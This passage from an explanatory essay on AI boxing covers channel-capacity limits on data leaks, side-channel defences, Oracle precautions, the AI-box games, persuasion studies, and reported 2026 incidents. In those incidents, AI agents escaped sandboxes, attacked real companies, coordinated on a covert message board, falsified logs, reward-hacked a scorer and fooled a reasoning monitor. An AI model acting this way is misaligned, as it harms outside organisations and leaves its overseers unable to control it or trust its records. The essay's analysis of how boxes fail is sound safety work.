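where *C* is in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies available, in hertz), *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. An old telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. If somebody turns up the noise until it is 1,000 times stronger than the signal, the limit drops to about 4 bits per second.

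No code can reliably carry information faster than this limit, so it applies to a superintelligence and to every method of using a given medium, including those nobody has invented. But as long as any signal gets through, *S* and *C* are both above zero. Noise and shielding can therefore make a channel extremely slow, but they can't close it completely.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) applies the theorem to whole data centres. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of superintelligence, but this survey is about countries that have agreed to limit AI development and want to check one another's data centres. It examines whether a data centre's owner could smuggle data past inspectors who monitor the network cables.

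The survey's central claim is that there are a finite number of physically independent channels and that defenders can cover them all. It lists electromagnetic signals (including light in hidden optical fibres), sound in air, sound in solids, sound in cooling water, electrical signals in power lines, electrical signals in cooling water, and people with physical access. Heat, magnetism, radioactivity and gravitational waves also carry information, but so slowly that the survey leaves them out. The survey calls its central claim a strong one and invites criticism of the list.

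The defences work on both halves of the fraction *S*/*N*. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise that the sender can't predict and subtract. Sensors force anyone who wants to stay hidden to transmit quietly, while inspectors look for concealed equipment. If *P* is the most power the sender can use without detection, *a* is the fraction that gets through the shielding and *J* is the power of the jamming, then

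*C* ≤ *B* log₂(1 + *aP*/*J*).

To hold a channel with a bandwidth of a billion hertz to 1,000 bits per second, the jamming has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal that gets through. That ratio may be achievable, since MIRI notes that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. An enclosure for AI hardware would block less, because it needs openings for air, power and cables. The survey estimates that enclosure materials for a group of eight server racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or up to about 0.5% of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections.

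These results come from a three-week study, and the author recommends that somebody build a prototype and try to defeat it. The general approach is still promising for boxing, because all methods that use the same medium have to share its capacity.

The list of media might itself be incomplete. Cohen and colleagues list four and MIRI lists seven or more, but that is mostly because MIRI divides sound and electricity according to what carries them. Undiscovered physics is a more worrying possibility, since a proof can show only that a leak is impossible if current theories are right. But physicists have tested those theories very thoroughly at everyday energies, and they would probably have noticed an unknown force strong enough to carry a useful signal out of a computer. The risk that a defender misapplies known physics is surely larger. Bird and Layzell were surprised when their circuit picked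 up radio waves, even though anyone would have included radio in a list of media.

### What a few kilobits per second can carry

MIRI's survey accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second because that is far too slow to move a large model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second, copying it out would take about three and a half years.

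| Total leak | Message of 1,000 characters | Model of 70 gigabytes | Model of one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 2.2 hours | 18,000 years | 250,000 years |
| 5,000 bits per second | 1.6 seconds | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 500,000 bits per second | 0.02 seconds | 13 days | 6 months |

The last row assumes 100 enclosures because the survey's cap applies to each enclosure, and a large data centre has many. If each leaked 5,000 bits per second, and the copies of the AI inside them divided up the work, the smaller model could be copied out in under two weeks. To limit the total leak, a designer would need a much lower cap for each enclosure or another barrier around the whole building.

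Three and a half years is also short for a box that has to last forever. A cap on the rate only delays the theft of a particular model, unless the operators find the leak or delete the model first. It offers hardly any protection against a short harmful message, which gets out in seconds.

Some differences between the survey's imagined opponent and a boxed superintelligence favor the AI, but others favor the opponent. The opponent owns the building, can hide transmitters in the equipment and has people outside ready to receive the signals. A boxed AI starts with none of these advantages, so a cap that holds against a hostile government may be stricter than the AI's situation requires.

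On the other hand, the government in the survey has agreed to be monitored and loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. Much of the survey's optimism depends on this reversal of the usual position in security, where the defender loses after a single mistake. The inspectors can, for example, keep some of their sensors' abilities secret so the government never knows what is safe to try. An AI that expected its operators to delete it after one failed attempt might be just as cautious, but one that expected them to replace it soon anyway would have little to lose by trying. And if a successful escape is final, catching the AI a minute later is no use, whereas inspectors who discover last month's smuggling can still end the agreement or impose sanctions.

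The cap also has to stay in place. Jammers wear out, doors have to open for repairs, and new hardware needs new holes in the enclosure. The Shannon-Hartley theorem puts no useful limit on physical access, the last entry on MIRI's list. A technician who walks out with a one-terabyte drive moves as much data in a minute as the 5,000-bit-per-second leak would in half a century. Only guards and searches prevent that, and they depend on people whom the AI may be able to influence.

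## Can people use a boxed AI's answers without becoming a way out?

Even if no technician ever enters the room, a boxed AI is useful only if somebody reads its answers. David Chalmers saw this dilemma in his own 2010 proposal to confine early AI systems to simulated worlds, because even watching the simulation lets some information out.

Chalmers thought this information mattered because people would control the exit. Developers would presumably keep some way of connecting the simulated world to the real one, since many of the benefits of advanced AI depend on it. A superintelligence that could talk to its developers and understood human psychology could work out what would make them open that connection. Even if they refused to talk to it, an AI that had read human writing could behave in whatever way would lead its observers to let it out. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep facts about people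 away from the AI as well, but he suspected it could still infer something about its designers from quirks in their design. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using for earlier, weaker systems.

The dilemma doesn't show that even a small amount of information is enough for an escape. A prisoner who can only nod or shake his head can affect his jailer, but he would struggle to persuade the jailer to release him. Boxing could still work if some answers are informative enough to be useful but too limited to manipulate the people who read them.

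### Precautions for questioning an Oracle

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom looked for ways to make an Oracle AI's answers safer to use. They considered physical security "reasonably easy" and thought the main weakness was the people who would deal with the Oracle. Their worry about people has held up better than their confidence about hardware, which looks optimistic now because they were writing two years before Guri's group published its first method for crossing an air gap and six years before Spectre and Meltdown.

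They advised keeping the barriers simple. If a box has several input channels and twenty staff with different permissions, a clever AI may be able to exploit that complexity by playing one part of the system off against another. An isolated computer with a few operators offers fewer opportunities. But even with the simplest barrier, a person still reads the AI's answers, and the barrier has no influence over what that person does next.

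They also advised narrowing the questions. An Oracle that only answers questions about materials science has less need to understand people, and fewer chances to influence them, than one that advises on elections. But many of the questions people would most want to ask a superintelligence are about human affairs. The AI might also infer a lot about the people outside from what they ask and how they phrase it.

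The strictest precaution limits the Oracle to three answers: yes, no and undetermined. Without the third, it would have to give a misleading yes or no to a badly posed question. With only these answers, the Oracle can't flatter, threaten or argue with its readers, but it also can't explain its reasoning for them to check. People also have to think of the right questions themselves.

### What twenty answers can carry

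Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible messages. If "undetermined" is also allowed, the number of combinations rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A text reply of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, carries up to 8,000 bits.

The person asking the questions decides what the million possible messages are, which limits their use for manipulation. Suppose an engineer asks whether each of 20 alloys will survive a certain temperature. Every combination of yes-or-no answers is a statement about alloys, so the AI can't use one to plead for its release. The remaining danger is a false answer, since a single wrong yes could cause an accident if that alloy is going into a reactor and nobody can test it first.

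This protection also depends on people asking fairly few questions. Any text or computer program is a string of bits, so an impatient user could extract one by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on. A 10-kilobyte program would require 80,000 answers, which would take about 11 years at 20 questions a day but less than a day at one question per second. The user would then have a program written by the AI, as if its answers had never been restricted.

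Operators who limit the form of the answers therefore also need to limit their number, but a box that stays in use forever has no natural limit. They can at least reserve the AI's limited output for the questions where it is most useful. An automatic test that reports only "pass" or "fail" gives the AI very little opportunity to influence people. A researcher who reads pages of the AI's reasoning may learn much more, but also gives it far more opportunity to influence them.

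### Resetting the AI between answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested restoring the Oracle to an earlier state after each answer. It would then have no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't gradually befriend a gatekeeper or learn from its failed attempts. This weakens the premise that permanent boxing gives the AI unlimited time, because an AI that is reset every hour never has more than an hour to think, however long the box stays in use.

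Even if the AI is reset after each run, the people outside remember earlier answers, act on them and may include the results in later questions. An AI that worked out what was happening could leave coded messages for its later runs in its answers, or adopt a long-term plan that each run would recognise and continue. Giving successive runs unrelated subjects would make this harder. Resets also rule out questions that need a lot of accumulated context, and good behaviour in thousands of short runs may not predict how the AI would behave in a long one. Even with resets, a small risk in each run accumulates over the life of a permanent box.

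### The AI-box games

Some people don't accept that this risk exists, because they think a gatekeeper can always say no. In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing that claim with a role-playing game. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out.

Yudkowsky published a full set of rules after the second game. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer the other player real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being illogical or simply refusing, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

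Yudkowsky played the AI in both 2002 games. He would have paid the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he had failed, but both gatekeepers let him out. He later wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

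*AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes a longer series by Justin Corwin, who played 26 games with no time limit. He also got out in many of them, but not all. Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him.

Other people have since played the game with mixed results. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper let the AI out with no money at stake. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

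These games are weak evidence about how often a gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky won three of his five, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for his success rate. That range assumes the gatekeepers were a random sample, but most were people with a strong interest in AI risk. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A player might have given in because they thought a publicised defeat would draw attention to the dangers of AI, a reason that would not apply to the gatekeeper of a real superintelligence. Yudkowsky reports that he kept to the rules, but nobody outside the games can confirm it.

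The game is easier than real gatekeeping because the gatekeeper has to last only a couple of hours against a human being, not a whole career against a superintelligence. It is harder because a real gatekeeper could walk away, sleep on a request or ask a colleague. In the game, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also invents the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. And the gatekeeper has much less reason to keep a resolution when breaking it means losing $10 than when it might mean a catastrophe.

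A gatekeeper's inability to imagine giving in is poor evidence that it won't happen. In the games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a superintelligent AI and couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. Within an evening, at least two such people let out a human playing the AI.

### How persuasive are current models?

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models from four companies with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The figures below show how much further opinions moved than after a non-political chat.

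| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after they had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI was about four points more persuasive.

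The AI wrote far more than its human rivals, averaging 294 words per reply, and it replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to about the debaters' length and speed, roughly 55 words after a minute and a half, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. This is the best experimental support for limiting a boxed AI's answers, because even a fairly mild limit makes current models less persuasive. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater, and a superintelligence might choose its 55 words much better.

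Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. That is a bad sign for any box that relies on a gatekeeper to notice the AI's deception.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a gatekeeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to open the box, so this drop is less reassuring for boxing than it would be for an election a year away.

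More than one experiment has produced such results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

However, people in these studies have agreed to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version for the same period, then had one conversation in which a chatbot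 openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change, though a broader measure of opinion showed a very small effect. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw it come up. But participants whose usual conversations offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

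This result is a reason to ask only narrow questions. An Oracle that answers only questions about alloys would have even fewer openings than the covert chatbot, and anything it wrote about its own release would stand out. A gatekeeper who chats freely with the AI every day is more like the participants who had the open conversation. The study can't show how well a superintelligence would use a brief opening, and its designers instructed the chatbot to be restrained.

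### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Changing somebody's opinion of a policy is much easier than getting a trained gatekeeper to release an AI. The survey participants risked nothing by changing their answers, and nobody had asked them to resist. A gatekeeper has already decided to refuse, knows that the AI may be lying, and could lose their job by giving in. They might even come to believe that the AI deserves to be free and still not release it, just as a prison officer who thinks a sentence is unjust doesn't usually unlock the cell.

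Even when Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, it was a small one. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised average donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The AI was clearly better than the canvassers at getting people to act, but donating part of a small bonus to a well-known charity breaks no rule and is hard to regret.

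*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment somewhat closer to the gatekeeper's situation. In it, 120 people each made four decisions with the help of an AI adviser. In half of the cases, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate or grant it access to their entire home directory. The adviser achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of those cases. When a second AI watched the conversation and privately warned the user about possible manipulation, the figure dropped to 30.4%.

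The second AI was an older and weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for plans to use trusted, weaker systems to watch a stronger one. But its warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow good advice from honest advisers. A failure rate of 30.4% would be terrible for a gatekeeper, but the participants were untrained members of the public with no rule to follow, and some would probably have made the bad choice without any persuasion, so the study's failure rates don't show how often a professional would fail.

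At least one tester has broken his employer's rules on behalf of a chatbot. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. He published confidential conversations with it and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him. There is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to cause this. Lemoine was one of many people who worked with the model, but a superintelligence might need only one person's help to escape.

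Average effects can mislead, mainly because an average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moves a little or that a few people move a long way. For a box, the most persuadable gatekeeper matters more than the typical one. A permanent box will have many gatekeepers over the years, and some will be tired, lonely or angry with their employer.

Operators can make a single persuaded gatekeeper less dangerous by requiring several people to approve a release, imposing a delay and keeping some of the approvers from reading anything the AI writes. One commenter on the frustrated AI player's account said he would respond to a real boxed AI by thinking overnight and consulting other smart people. That is sensible, but colleagues who read the same messages may be persuaded by the same argument. Yudkowsky suggested a future variant of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be a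 better test of a well-run box than the one-to-one version.

None of these measures helps much if the AI never asks for release. Yudkowsky's rules don't count it as a win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. The operators of a real box might accept such a blueprint and build the device while following every procedure. To prevent this, they would have to check the AI's answers, which is easier in some subjects than in others. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. A new drug needs years of trials, which detect only the harms that researchers think to measure.

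## What happened when real AI systems were kept in sandboxes?

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so people have judged boxing by lists of escape channels, proofs, games and surveys. More direct evidence came in 2026, when several AI models, all well short of superintelligence, reached computers that their operators had meant to keep them away from.

Most of these cases began as tests of hacking ability. Before releasing a model, developers want to know the worst it could do, so they switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack and tell the model to attack a practice target. The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve some secret text, the "flag". The sandbox is meant to confine the attack to the practice target. Any conclusion about the models' goals should take into account that they had been told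 to break into something.

### A model with orders to escape

Blain proposed checking sandbox code with a solver after an early version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox in an Anthropic test. The model was following instructions from another AI model playing its user, which had told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. Although the sandbox could reach only a few approved services, the model got through to the wider internet and sent the message. The researcher found out from an unexpected email.

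The model had only followed instructions when it escaped. It then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites without being asked. Anthropic interpreted this as an effort to demonstrate its success and called it concerning.

Anthropic also denies that this was a full escape. The sandbox was a different computer from the one that ran the model and held its weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

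During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions without being told to. Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model occasionally did this to download data that gave it a shortcut on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. At those rates, a million episodes would include about 100 successful breaches. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used its access only to complete the task.

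OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work alone for hours or days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, the model found a real improvement on a public AI benchmark. It had been told to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules called for entrants to submit their code publicly. Trying to do both, the model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published the code. Other entrants then copied its improvement. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

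The direct harm was slight, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing tests had not captured failures of this kind. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

### An internet connection nobody knew about

In four other incidents, Claude models could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox. The security company Irregular had built the tests for Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected. The instructions said each model was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

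Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the incidents. In one, the test's fictional company happened to share its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke into it in four runs. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later reported that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

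Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

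After an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the remaining incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data.

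In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which practice networks they could attack and that several systems were off limits, but not what they could do on the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, and described the incident as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, neither of which appears to have done much damage, and another company's models were responsible for the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in this test.

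None of this required superhuman ingenuity. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. These incidents are poor evidence that an AI will find channels people have never thought of. But an internet connection is the most obvious escape channel, and two companies with considerable security expertise left one open for months. Sean McGurk's teams had found the same mistake in industrial control networks that their owners thought were isolated.

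### The sandbox OpenAI had tested

The most serious case involved a sandbox that OpenAI had sealed off from the internet and tested. The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult set of 898 hacking tasks, with each AI agent (a copy of a model that uses software tools to work on a task) in its own sandbox. The sandboxes had one opening, an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, used them to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

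The trouble started in training, two months before the breach. On 12 May, an agent left a note in the software service asking whether others had found a missing file. Other agents began to read and answer such notes, and the service became an unofficial message board. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet. By 4 July, the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt service went into use, agents got back onto the internet and set up another board.

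This result should worry anyone who expects to make a box safe by repairing each flaw as it appears. The repairs may well have closed every route the team knew about, but in less than a day the agents found one the team had missed.

A boxed AI may also have other boxed AIs to communicate with, as these agents did through the message board. A covert channel needs a receiver, and here each agent could be a receiver for the others. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but an agent that discovered a flaw could tell the others, and an agent that ran out of ideas could continue where another had stopped. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model has to close the channels between its boxes as well as those leading out.

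An inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a total of thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages.

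The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in a forensic analysis reported by The Decoder. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

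### How long did it take anyone to notice?

The delays ranged from days to months.

| Incident | Began | Operators noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| The other three Claude incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to three or four months |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 10–11 July | 19–20 July | About nine days |
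| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | Three days at most |

Anthropic searched its test runs for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. By the end of July it had reached two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything. The review missed the January incident, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

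Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI's delay was partly a failure to pass on what its staff had already seen. In late May, one team had observed an agent using the message board and had also seen forbidden internet access. The people who handled the crash in July didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. To keep a system boxed permanently, warnings would have to reach people who could act on them, through decades of staff changes.

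OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but the company wasn't running it on these tests. When it tried the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In a similar experiment, Anthropic's new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents. However, a monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was taking place in a simulation. An AI gatekeeper can evidently be persuaded too, even by an argument that isn't addressed to it.

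Some of OpenAI's agents also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts in the inquiry, agents had deliberately produced false records of what their commands had done. All were crude trials that a reader could easily spot. Agents altered some other logs too, though the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts they relied on. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list accurate logs among the guarantees a container must provide, and hundreds of agents had an interest in falsifying logs within days of finding out how the scoring worked.

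In every case, people regained control once they understood what was happening. AISI contained the activity in its test about an hour after detecting it, and OpenAI shut its research model down and locked its weights away. None of these escapes was permanent, so they don't confirm the assumption that one open channel is enough for a permanent escape. They do show how long an AI might have to make an escape permanent, if it were able and wanted to.

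### Were the models trying to get free?

Both companies concluded that their models were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents coordinated with each other, had goals beyond the exercise or tried to avoid oversight. OpenAI blamed "reward hacking", or getting a high score by unintended means. Its agents were looking for the test answers and had identified Hugging Face as a possible source.

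OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the breach were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept going instead of giving up. Within four hours, they had worked out a way to cheat on every task, but they believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Greenblatt found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The break-in was pointless for many of them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the answer.

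The incidents are relevant to a motivated superintelligence because getting out of a sandbox can help an AI get a high score on a test. OpenAI's agents are a real case of something like Bostrom's pi calculator. They acquired the aim of reaching the internet because it was useful for doing well on the test, though nobody had given them that aim.

According to OpenAI, some agents went further: they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts roughly this behavior. But these are only a few models, trained in similar ways by one company, so we can't infer how common the pattern would be among all the AIs people could build.

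The motive was also easier to weaken than one might expect from the thesis. When OpenAI reran the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, as we would expect from Omohundro's proviso "unless explicitly counteracted". Some agents refused to take part even without those measures. One read the messages about breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and left. Another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but was told not to in a reply on the board. That proposal was the closest any of these agents came to escaping by persuasion.

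But most agents refusing isn't enough to keep a box secure. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99% chance of behaving well, the chance of all of them behaving well would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 170,000. The agents weren't independent, and they often influenced one another for the worse. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then read "GO" in a message from another agent and treated it as permission.

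The companies' evidence about motive comes largely from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that leads a model to act. In July, Anthropic accepted the explanation that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated, and it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' judgement. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

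Anthropic changed its mind after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its PyPI attack with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

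The research model that voluntarily stopped its attack kept attacking in most of the similar reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, which gave them an excuse to treat real companies as part of the exercise. This is a problem for Chalmers's proposal to keep early AI systems in simulated worlds, because an AI that thinks nothing around it is real may have fewer scruples if it reaches something real.

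Newer models don't consistently behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

### How good are they at breaking in?

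The incidents show what models did when an opportunity arose, but not how capable they are, because nobody controlled the conditions. Measuring capability requires tests with a fixed target. AISI published one in March, SandboxEscapeBench, which it calls the first benchmark to systematically measure whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes.

AISI also builds simulated company networks and asks models to take them over. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

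By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network has stronger security and that its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found their own routes without human help and succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be fairly unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78%, but they don't show that it would always succeed.

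The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a real attack, a criminal using the public version of the model would face the safeguards, and the target company might have staff watching. The operators of a box should be watching too, so the lack of defenders makes the test easier than a real escape. The head start matters less for judging escape, because a boxed AI also begins with some access to the system it is attacking.

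Some targets are still too hard for the models that the company Irregular tested in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular asked them to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

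Models are also good at learning about the place they are kept. In the spring, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The sandbox was an ordinary research platform, and Dalrymple's proposal to keep a boxed AI ignorant of its surroundings would need a far stricter one.

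### Were these fair tests of a box?

These sandboxes were everyday research tools, not designed to hold a superintelligence. Their operators had accepted some risk for convenience, for example by letting agents install software. Irregular's sandboxes were misconfigured. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended, which seems right.

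Better sandboxes have also held. When outside testers put Mythos Preview in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, it found no new way out. That result got much less attention than the email in the park. Successful containment rarely makes the news, so people who follow the subject through headlines will hear about nearly all the known escapes but hardly any of the cases where the sandbox worked.

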